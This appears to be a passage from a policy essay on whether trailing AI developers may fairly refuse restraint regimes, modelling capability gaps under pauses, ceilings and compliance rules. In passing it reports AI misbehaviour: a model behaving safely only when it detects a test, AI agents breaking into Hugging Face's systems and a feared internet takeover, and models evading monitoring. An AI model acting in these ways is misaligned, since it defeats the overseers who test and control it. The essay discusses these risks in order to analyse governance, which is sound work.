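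An objector also accepts the fair part of the burden. A start-up might reject a freeze on training but let outside testers examine its models, and fix what they find before release. Token safety measures are common enough in other industries, and an AI developer could likewise publish a safety policy that never affects a decision, or test only for dangers that its models are too weak to pose. Outside testers with access to the released model can expose such tests. Release dates and contracts can show whether the developer ever gave up time or money for safety. Precautions that its customers would have demanded anyway still protect people, though they reveal little about its motives.

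Objecting openly also matters, although openness proves little by itself. Cullity points out that a fare-dodger who makes no secret of her plan is just as unfair as one who hides it. Secrecy is stronger evidence of free-riding, although it sometimes has a good reason. Rawls recognizes conscientious evasion, such as secretly breaking a fugitive slave law, where openness could send the fugitive back to slavery. A developer that fears only a fine has no such reason to hide. It may still fake openness by protesting about one model while secretly training a larger one, which chip purchases, electricity use and employees' testimony could reveal.

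A sincere objector would have made the same complaint had it been ahead. This test resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. Nobody can observe directly what a company would have said, but its history and other lines of business can provide evidence. A company that trails in language models may lead in robotics. If it supports a rule in robotics that it condemns as entrenchment in language models, its objection probably depends on its rank. Since any company can claim that it would have objected, old testimony, lobbying records and internal messages are better evidence than its current statements. A company can honestly change its mind, but it should be able to point to something that changed besides its rank.

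Finally, an objector accepts the same limits when dealing with developers behind it. A laboratory that demands chips and a vote from the leaders should support similar access for smaller laboratories. Being willing to let everyone else refuse is not enough. Cullity describes a polluting fisherman who would be happy for the others to pollute too, but calls this preference irrational because the fisherman's livelihood depends on a clean lake. A promise to treat smaller rivals well also requires no sacrifice while they are far behind. Better evidence comes from the developer's licence terms, the rules it lobbies for at home and what it does when a smaller rival starts to catch up.

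Actions that require a developer to give something up should count for more than statements. Rawls says that people who break a law in protest can "give bond of [their] sincerity" by acting openly and accepting the penalty. A developer can do something similar by delaying a profitable release, or by keeping its word after the others have met its terms.

### Mixed motives

Almost every developer that objects to a limit would gain from its removal, but that doesn't make its complaint false. A burden of 18 is unfair whether the company objecting to it is cynical or sincere, and whoever wrote the terms should correct them in either case. Rawls says that self-interest can't be the sole ground of civil disobedience, which leaves room for protesters with something to gain. Arneson separates the wrongness of an act from its motives. Taking someone's car without permission is wrong even without bad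 intentions. By the same reasoning, greed doesn't make it wrong to refuse an unfair burden.

But a developer's complaint about unfair terms may be true and still not excuse its refusal. Cullity requires the refusal itself to be a way of raising a legitimate objection. He notes that gangsters can free-ride on their own extortion racket, because the racket's immorality doesn't make it fair for one of them to cheat the rest. Similarly, a company that would reject any pause isn't excused just because the proposal it receives happens to be unfair. The leading developers should still improve the proposal, and if the company refuses the improved version, that would suggest unfairness wasn't its real reason.

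Sincere people will also misjudge unfairness. Rawls observes that judgments about economic justice depend on theory, statistics and "plain hunch", and that the influence of self-interest on them is hard to check. Executives of a trailing laboratory may sincerely overestimate how unfair a pause is to them, and the leaders may sincerely underestimate it. This is a good reason to let an outside arbitrator examine both sides' figures.

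### Duties that survive a sound objection

The terms of a restraint regime divide burdens among developers, but the people a dangerous model might injure are mostly outsiders. Rawls counts the duty not to harm others among the natural duties, which people have regardless of their institutions or agreements, so someone who is cruel can't excuse it by saying they never promised to be kind. Rawls adds that one aim of the law of nations is to make states recognize these duties too.

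Even if a laboratory may refuse an unfair cap on training, it must not release a model it has reason to think would help someone cause mass casualties. It owes that restraint to the potential victims, and the leaders' unfairness to the laboratory does not reduce that duty.

This duty demands less than full membership of a restraint regime. The laboratory must take precautions in proportion to the danger of its own models, but it need not stay behind other developers. If competent testers work for a scheme whose fees are unfair, the laboratory should use them, or find equally good ones, while it disputes the fees. It may argue that its release would add little to the dangers that stronger public models already pose, but it needs to support that claim with evidence about risk, not with how the leaders have treated it.

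People also have a duty to help others in danger when they can do so without excessive risk or loss. Suppose a laboratory outside the scheme discovers that its model behaves safely only when it detects a test. Other developers' models may have the same flaw, and warning them would involve little risk or loss. The laboratory should warn them even while it rejects their terms.

The duty to help create fair arrangements when this requires little sacrifice applies especially to an objector. A developer that says it knows what is wrong with a proposal usually has the means to draft a better one and send someone to the negotiations. It can disclose the figures behind its complaint, with protection for trade secrets, or let inspectors test a verification method on some of its computers. If it denounces the terms and does none of this, it fails in the duty even if its complaint is sound. The leaders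 have the same duty and more money to fulfil it. If they refuse to discuss their terms, they may deserve more blame for the lack of an agreement than the developer that rejected those terms.

### The comparison with civil disobedience

Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Many refusals of AI restraint, such as declining a voluntary pause, break no law. Civil disobedience is still a useful comparison because people who practise it reject one part of an arrangement while showing respect for the rest.

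They also choose carefully which rules to break. In Rawls's example, a government passes a vague and harsh law against treason. Committing treason would be the wrong way to protest, but protesters might break a traffic or trespass law instead. A developer that objects to a testing rule could go to court, or skip the paperwork for a harmless model and accept the fine, but it should not release a dangerous model untested. Developers need to take more care than most protesters because a sit-in ends when the protesters go home, while nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

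Developers also differ from most protesters in that refusal can make them richer. A developer could answer the suspicion that it is refusing for profit by keeping the disputed model off the market, or by setting aside its earnings from the model, until a court or arbitrator decides.

Rawls reserves civil disobedience for substantial and clear injustices that remain after normal appeals have failed. It is often clear when people have been denied a vote, but unfair economic burdens are harder to establish, and he thinks ordinary politics should usually deal with them. By this standard, having no say is a better reason for open defiance than bearing an unfair economic burden. He also warns that many groups may have equally good cases, and that disorder could follow if they all acted on them. A dozen small laboratories with the same grievance could destroy a pause by defying it, even if any one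 of them alone may do little damage. The laboratories might do better to press their complaint together while each keeps to most of the limits.

This theory assumes a nearly just democratic society whose members share a conception of justice, which rival states do not clearly have. Nathan Miller extends civil disobedience to states in a much graver case, unlawful military intervention to stop massive human rights abuses. He argues that a state that intervenes can still respect international law if it acts publicly and conscientiously, prefers non-violence and is willing to accept the legal consequences. A government that refused AI limits, trained models in secret and threatened to retaliate against any penalty would not fit this model, even if its complaint about the limits were correct.

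### The emergency argument

Supporters of restraint may reply that there is no time to negotiate fair terms. If a catastrophic model could be months away and an international agreement takes years, arguing over shares might endanger everyone, including the trailing developers. In a genuine emergency, the fifth laboratory should accept even a burden of 18 for a few months. The other four should still compensate it once the danger has passed. If each gave it 2 units, all five would have a burden of 10.

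The trailing developers can reasonably reply that the leaders can always declare an emergency. The leaders know most about their own unreleased models, and a sudden freeze may protect their position. If each emergency leads to another, the settlement never comes. Urgency can also help justify refusal. Rawls notes that people who refuse an order on conscientious grounds may have no time to make their case, and he often excuses them from trying other remedies first. If the leaders are too hurried to negotiate, they can't fault a developer for refusing before it has exhausted every appeal.

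The history of the 2026 proposals weakens the claim that fairness must wait. The July statement sought only an option for later use, which left time to negotiate its terms. By September, when Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown, the argument from urgency was stronger, but the leaders had also had several months to work on fair terms. Arneson's point about benefits provided without negotiation applies here too, so leaders who neglect to negotiate and then plead a lack of time should have a weaker claim to obedience.

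Trailing developers should therefore ask for evidence before they accept unfair terms as an emergency measure. The leaders should show independent experts what alarmed them, and they should stop first. OpenAI's pause in August met the second requirement, since it restricted only OpenAI. The measure should cover only the activity that causes the danger, so that an alarm about one kind of training run doesn't become a reason to restrict chip sales or publication in general. It should expire on a fixed date unless the members, including the trailing ones, vote to renew it. The leaders would then have to produce fresh evidence for each renewal, and the trailing developers could negotiate the permanent terms in the meantime.

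## How different limits change the gap between leaders and followers

Trailing developers often say that restraint would entrench the leaders by preserving or widening their lead. Some limits would do that, but others would narrow it. Suppose a leading developer has a capability of 100, a follower has 25, and each doubles its capability every year. The leader is four times as capable, and the follower is two years behind because it needs two doublings to reach the leader's present level.

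With no rule, this follower never catches up. After four years the leader has 1,600 and the follower 400, so the ratio is still four to one and the follower is still two years behind. The follower can fairly blame a rule only for leaving it worse off than this.

### Five rules

A freeze in place holds the leader at 100 and the follower at 25. The ratio stays at four to one, but the follower no longer reaches 100 in two years, and it cannot catch up by growing faster than the leader. Without a rule, a follower that quadrupled its capability every year would catch up after two years, when both would be at 400.

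A common ceiling of 200 stops the leader after one year. The follower needs three doublings to reach it, which take three years, so the leader waits two years for the follower to catch up.

If a rule halves everyone's growth rate, each developer doubles its capability every two years. The rule keeps the ratio at four to one but stretches the lag from two years to four, because two doublings now take four years. The leader therefore has each new ability to itself for longer. Without the rule, it would be the only developer with a capability of 200 from year one to year three, compared with year two to year six under the rule.

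If only the follower slows, to a doubling every two years, the leader reaches 1,600 after four years and the follower reaches 100, a ratio of sixteen to one. Chip export controls are meant to have roughly this effect on China.

If the leader alone pauses, the follower reaches 100 in two years and then overtakes it unless the leader resumes.

| Rule | Leader after four years | Follower after four years | What happens to the gap |
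|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,600 | 400 | Stays at four to one and two years |
| Freeze in place | 100 | 25 | Stays at four to one; catching up ends |
| Common ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 | Closes after three years |
| Everyone at half speed | 400 | 100 | Stays at four to one; lag grows to four years |
| Only the follower at half speed | 1,600 | 100 | Widens to sixteen to one |
| Only the leader pauses | 100 | 400 | Closes after two years, then reverses |

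The half-speed rule treats both developers alike from today, but the leader went from 25 to 100 in two years with no limit, and the follower would need four years to do the same. The ladder complaint is about this difference.

A common ceiling avoids the problem because it depends on capability, so it stops the leader and the follower at the same point. A slowdown could work the same way. Suppose developers may double every year until they reach 100, and only every two years after that. After two years the leader has 200 and the follower 100. From then on the ratio stays at two to one and the lag at two years. The frontier advances just as slowly as under the half-speed rule, but the follower doesn't take longer than the leader did to make the same progress. However, a second developer reaches 100 sooner, which matters if 100 is already dangerous.

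A cap on computing power limits an input to training, so it can stop developers at different levels of capability. Suppose capability rises in step with computing power, but the follower's methods need twice as much of it for the same result. A cap that stops the leader at a capability of 200 would stop the follower at 100. Leaders do seem to get a lot out of modest training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. A cap at that level would barely affect Anthropic but could stop a less efficient rival.

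### What the numbers leave out

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. The example gives each developer a single number, so it does not distinguish between capabilities. It also leaves out several factors that would change the result.

Outsiders usually see only the models a company releases. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If the leader's public model has a capability of 100 but its internal model has 200, the follower is really three years behind. A freeze on releases would let the leader's internal work continue.

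Revenue and users also affect the gap. During a freeze the leader can keep selling its better product and spend the income on chips and staff. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row when Amodei published his September essay. Suppose the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 25, and the money lets the leader double every nine months once the freeze ends, while the follower still takes a year. Three years later the leader has 1,600 and the follower 200, so the leader's advantage has grown from 4:1 to 8:1. Copying narrows the gap, since a follower can often reproduce a known result for less than it cost to discover.

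The most doubtful assumption is the constant growth rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures, which show its models' error in predicting text falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and proposes publishing how much of that work they do.

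Suppose this effect starts at 200, and any developer that reaches that level then doubles every six months. Without a ceiling, the leader reaches 200 after one year and 3,200 after three, when the follower has only just reached 200. The follower is still two years behind, but the ratio between them is now sixteen to one. A common ceiling of 200 would protect the follower's position far better than an unrestricted race. A trailing developer that expects such acceleration therefore has a competitive reason, as well as a safety reason, to want a ceiling.

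### Amodei's September essay and the "AI freeze"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was his worry, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, that a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

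He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The limit on the rate of progress most resembles halving everyone's growth rate. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An equal slowdown would preserve that lead, since it keeps the ratio between leaders and followers the same and lengthens the lag. But a trailing developer could quote the same sentence as evidence that pacing entrenches the leaders. Amodei also describes pacing as making sure that companies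 take adequate time to align and safeguard their models. If weaker models need less time, the limit would be closer to a slowdown that starts at a certain level of capability, and followers would lose much less.

The package also includes a slowdown that applies only to the followers, the Chinese laboratories. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that Amodei supports for restraining China. Suppose an agreement halves everyone's growth and export controls halve the follower's again. After four years the leader has 400 and the follower has 50, a ratio of eight to one.

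Some critics feared instead that a slowdown would help followers catch up. Leavy (2026) made this objection under the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection would be right if American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones didn't. If the leader moves at half speed and the follower at full speed, the follower catches up after four years, when each has 400.

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes critics who think a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. A freeze on every company would stop the others from catching up, but a slowdown that applied only to the largest would narrow the gap, at least in capability. The critics would then be right only if something else happened, such as the limit spreading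 to smaller companies, or the largest using the time to sign up customers and buy the chips that smaller ones need.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety requirements should apply to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems, and that the rules should not entrench incumbents. A follower would be exempt until it came close to the frontier. However, the costs of complying with safety rules can burden a small company even when the limit on capability doesn't.

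A leader has also slowed down on its own, though only briefly. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. If the leader in the example made no progress for six weeks, the follower's lag would fall from 104 weeks to 98, and the ratio from 4 to about 3.7. Anthropic's other research presumably continued, so its rivals will have gained less.

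### The November proposal for limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

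This proposal most resembles the common ceiling, except that the ceiling rises. It could be the best of the three for followers, because a limit relative to people is the same for every developer. But the follower gains only while the leader is waiting. If the ceiling starts at 200 and doubles every two years, the leader spends every second year waiting, and the follower draws level after four years. If the ceiling doubles every year, the leader never has to wait and the gap never closes. Downes (2026), an education technology writer, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which would be true if the ceiling always rose in time to keep the leader from waiting.

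The safeguards test could widen the gap. Suppose the leader needs one year at the ceiling of 200 to show that its safeguards work, and the follower, with fewer safety researchers, needs two. The leader moves on after year two and the follower after year five, so the gap grows from two years to three. If the leader shared its methods and the follower also needed only one year, the gap would stay at two.

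Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Where the first limit is set matters a great deal to followers. If it were set at the leader's present level, the leader would stop at once and the follower would catch up in two years. A much higher limit might not affect anyone for years.

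### Measuring the ceiling

OpenAI wants to measure capability using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores, arguing that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawback of showing competitors more clearly where the company stood.

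Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well.

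凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also objected that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

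These problems affect followers as well as safety. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but were 22 points apart in capability. A follower could therefore reach the common limit and still be well behind a leader with more experience in reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which a smaller company would struggle to match.

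Even the raw scores are hard to compare. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Spreading the same uncertainty over more tokens lowers the score per token. If a passage carries 100 units of uncertainty, a model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1 per token, and an equally good model that splits it into 125 scores 0.8. A per-token limit would make the second developer stop earlier even though its model is no better. Measuring uncertainty per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this unfairness.

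Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that, while a limit holds, companies can keep discovering more efficient training methods and save them for later. A better measure would not solve this problem. In the example, the leader and follower are level at 200 after three years. But if the leader's research has continued at its old pace, its methods could by then produce a model of 800, while the follower's could produce only 200. If the limit ends suddenly, the ratio soon returns to four to one. The follower would keep more of its gain if the ceiling rose in small steps, or if the leader's methods leaked. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because even a temporary delay provides extra time, but they would prefer to restrict the discovery of new training methods too.

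### Whether a follower cuts safety

Some people would accept entrenchment if it made AI safer, and fear that a follower will take risks to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's safe victory depends on how hostile the teams are; suppose here that the value is 0.5.

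When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.2 without prompting the follower to race. The follower could then win only by going below 0.1, which would give it an expected value of less than 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 times 0.5, or 0.1, so the follower holds back. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The leader is therefore limited to a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, the limit rises to 0.8, and with a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe because the follower no longer gains by racing. Here a close race is the most dangerous, and falling further behind makes the follower less inclined to cut safety.

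The answer changes if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, each team does best by setting its safety at two-thirds of its capability. A team with 0.9 chooses 0.6, and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weaker team is less careful because it needs more luck and speed to win. With five teams, the same two would choose 0.3 and 0.1, so adding teams makes the race more dangerous for everyone.

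Leaders can use the first result to argue for limits that preserve a wide gap, but the result assumes that the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. These assumptions fit AI badly. Developers release one model after another, a trailing company can do well selling cheaper models, and a model two years behind may still be dangerous. A distant follower therefore has reasons to keep developing AI, and its safety matters even if it never wins.

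The model also has no agreed limits. A common ceiling would give both teams less reason to cut safety for speed, because finishing first would be worth less if the other team could soon catch up. This requires each developer to believe that the others will stop at the ceiling too. Publishing scores, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, helps build that belief. Without a ceiling, though, the same openness could be harmful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases as teams know more about one another's capabilities.

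## Compliance costs, exemptions and who writes the rules

Start-ups and trailing Western companies often object more to the cost of proving that they follow safety rules than to a limit on capability. Testing a model, documenting the results and answering a regulator's questions take staff and money, and much of this work costs about the same however many customers a company has.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, and 0.1% for one that takes in $5 billion. If both would otherwise have a 20% profit margin, the small company loses half its profit and the large one loses 0.5%. The large company may have more models to test, but even if it paid ten times as much, the cost would be 1% of its revenue.

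A leader that already does what a rule requires pays almost nothing extra to comply. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that became law that September. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. If a leader already spends the $5 million by choice, the law raises only its rivals' costs. That helps the leader, but the rivals had been saving money by taking fewer precautions. Whether they have a fair complaint depends on whether their models are dangerous enough to need those precautions.

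### Evidence from European privacy law

Regulators began to enforce the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, which gave economists a chance to measure how a costly rule affects small suppliers. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them look like users in France. They recorded which outside technology suppliers each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement.

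One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. Concentration, or how much of the business goes to a few suppliers, had risen by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew.

By the end of 2018, both overall effects had disappeared. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. The recovery is hard to interpret because the researchers had no clean comparison group and websites had been adding suppliers for years. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the effect may have faded because companies adapted or because nobody enforced the law. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for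 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

These studies show that a rule can move business to large suppliers within days, long before compliance costs could bankrupt the small ones. The websites chose the large suppliers, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed less of a legal risk. A bank choosing an AI supplier might think the same way. But the 17% figure is not a forecast for frontier AI, where the cost of training already keeps the number of suppliers small. The GDPR's main duties also applied to companies of every size, while the American laws on frontier AI do not.

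Direct estimates of what AI rules cost are scarcer. In 2021 Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality management system that the EU's planned AI Act required for high-risk products. For a company with €10 million in revenue, that is about 2% to 3% of revenue. But the estimate was made before the law was final, and it covered products such as recruitment software.

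Frontier training runs are so expensive that compliance adds little to their cost. A $5 million compliance bill would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million run and 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run. A company that can afford such a run can't plausibly claim that publishing a safety policy would ruin it.

### Whom the thresholds exempt

Lawmakers have tried to spare small companies by setting thresholds. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller covered developers must publish a much shorter report, giving details such as the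 model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent more than $100 million on computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's revenue threshold instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are exempt.

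In July 2025 Anthropic suggested covering companies that reach about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* raised the revenue figure to $500 million but lowered the computing threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| Law or proposal | Computing power used in training | Size of developer that bears the full duties | Duties of smaller developers |
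|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million | Short report on each model, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue of about $500 million or more | Transparency report and other basic duties |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development | None |

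Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If that figure includes every stage of training that SB 53 counts, the law's reporting duties don't apply to most of those models. The lower computing threshold in Anthropic's own proposal would cover more of them.

The spending test also closes a gap in SB 53, which places only the lighter duties on a start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing, even if it trains one of the world's most powerful models.

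All these thresholds protect small developers, but trailing developers are not always small. Meta's models have often been behind the leaders', yet its revenue is far above $500 million. It has to meet the full duties and can easily pay for them, so it can't use the fixed-cost argument.

### Why start-ups say the exemptions don't spare them

Start-ups and their investors reply that an exemption may not help much in practice, because customers who know that the largest suppliers publish risk assessments may demand them from small suppliers too. The effects of the GDPR offer some support for this. Batikas and colleagues found that even websites with audiences outside the EU, which the regulation did not bind, cut their connections to technology suppliers. A rule can therefore change the behaviour of companies it doesn't cover, although this doesn't show that customers will demand risk assessments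 from every AI start-up.

Companies that adapt other developers' models have a different worry. Three business groups that wanted changes to SB 53 (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) complained that it did not say clearly enough who is responsible after an unaffiliated company substantially modifies a model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing that developer itself has used, including for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A small company that fine-tunes a large model therefore probably stays far below the threshold, but it may need a lawyer to confirm this.

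Exemptions can also change, so a start-up planning several years ahead can't be sure it will stay exempt. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new state office in New York can write rules under the RAISE Act.

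The same three business groups also attacked the size exemption for the opposite reason. They argued that SB 53 should regulate models by their risk rather than by their developer's size, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with powerful models. California's expert working group had also warned against thresholds based on the developer. The groups have a point on safety, since a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. But their remedy would impose the full duties on the companies that the exemption protects. Legislators can't satisfy both complaints, and a start-up that wants lighter duties should be wary of allies who object to its exemption.

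### Does a threshold hold back a growing company?

A revenue threshold could discourage a company from growing past it. Suppose the threshold is $500 million, the full duties cost $5 million a year more than the lighter ones, and a company keeps a fifth of each extra dollar it earns. If its revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, it makes $0.4 million more profit but owes the extra $5 million. It needs about $25 million in added revenue to cover that cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow by that much in less than four weeks, while one growing by 5% a year would need about a year.

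The revenue threshold is therefore a small step for fast-growing AI companies. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in September has until January to prepare. This delay weakens the law, because a company that grows from $400 million to $4 billion within a year keeps the lighter duties until that year ends.

Mandatory testing could be a much bigger barrier. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for outside testers to examine models above a computing threshold, and for the government to have the power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Suppose a start-up with no revenue spends $1.2 billion a year on research, which puts it above Anthropic's spending threshold. If its first model waits three months for a test, the start-up spends another $300 million before the model can earn anything, which is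 sixty times the $5 million bill. A leading developer facing the same wait can keep selling its older models.

Anthropic's head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the company's threshold. WIRED responded that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. These start-ups have the strongest grounds to object that a size threshold does not exempt them. Setting a deadline for the testers would answer much of that objection, as would letting a company book its test before training ends, and neither change would require anyone to release a dangerous model untested.

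### The charge of regulatory capture

The strongest accusations are against those who ask for the rules. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2023 that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were trying to capture AI regulation. In November 2025 he accused people who publicised an AI-assisted cyberattack of scaring the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. US Vice President JD Vance made a milder criticism at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the incumbent.

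Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes David Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state rules that hurt start-ups. In August 2026 Sacks said that a regulatory agency would create long queues for approval, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about queues, because a restaurant doesn't need a new inspection for every dish.

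Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". Amodei gave a fuller answer in October 2025 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. That argument works for start-ups that buy Anthropic's models, but not for those that want to compete with it. In August 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

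The exemption is good evidence for Amodei's side, since a company that wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. But it isn't conclusive, because the July 2025 proposal would have covered companies with a fifth of the revenue that SB 53 requires, and SB 53's own threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million only after opponents complained.

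### Evidence on capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, an exemption that Anthropic proposed is capture only if it also harms the public. The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, but didn't contact anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer.

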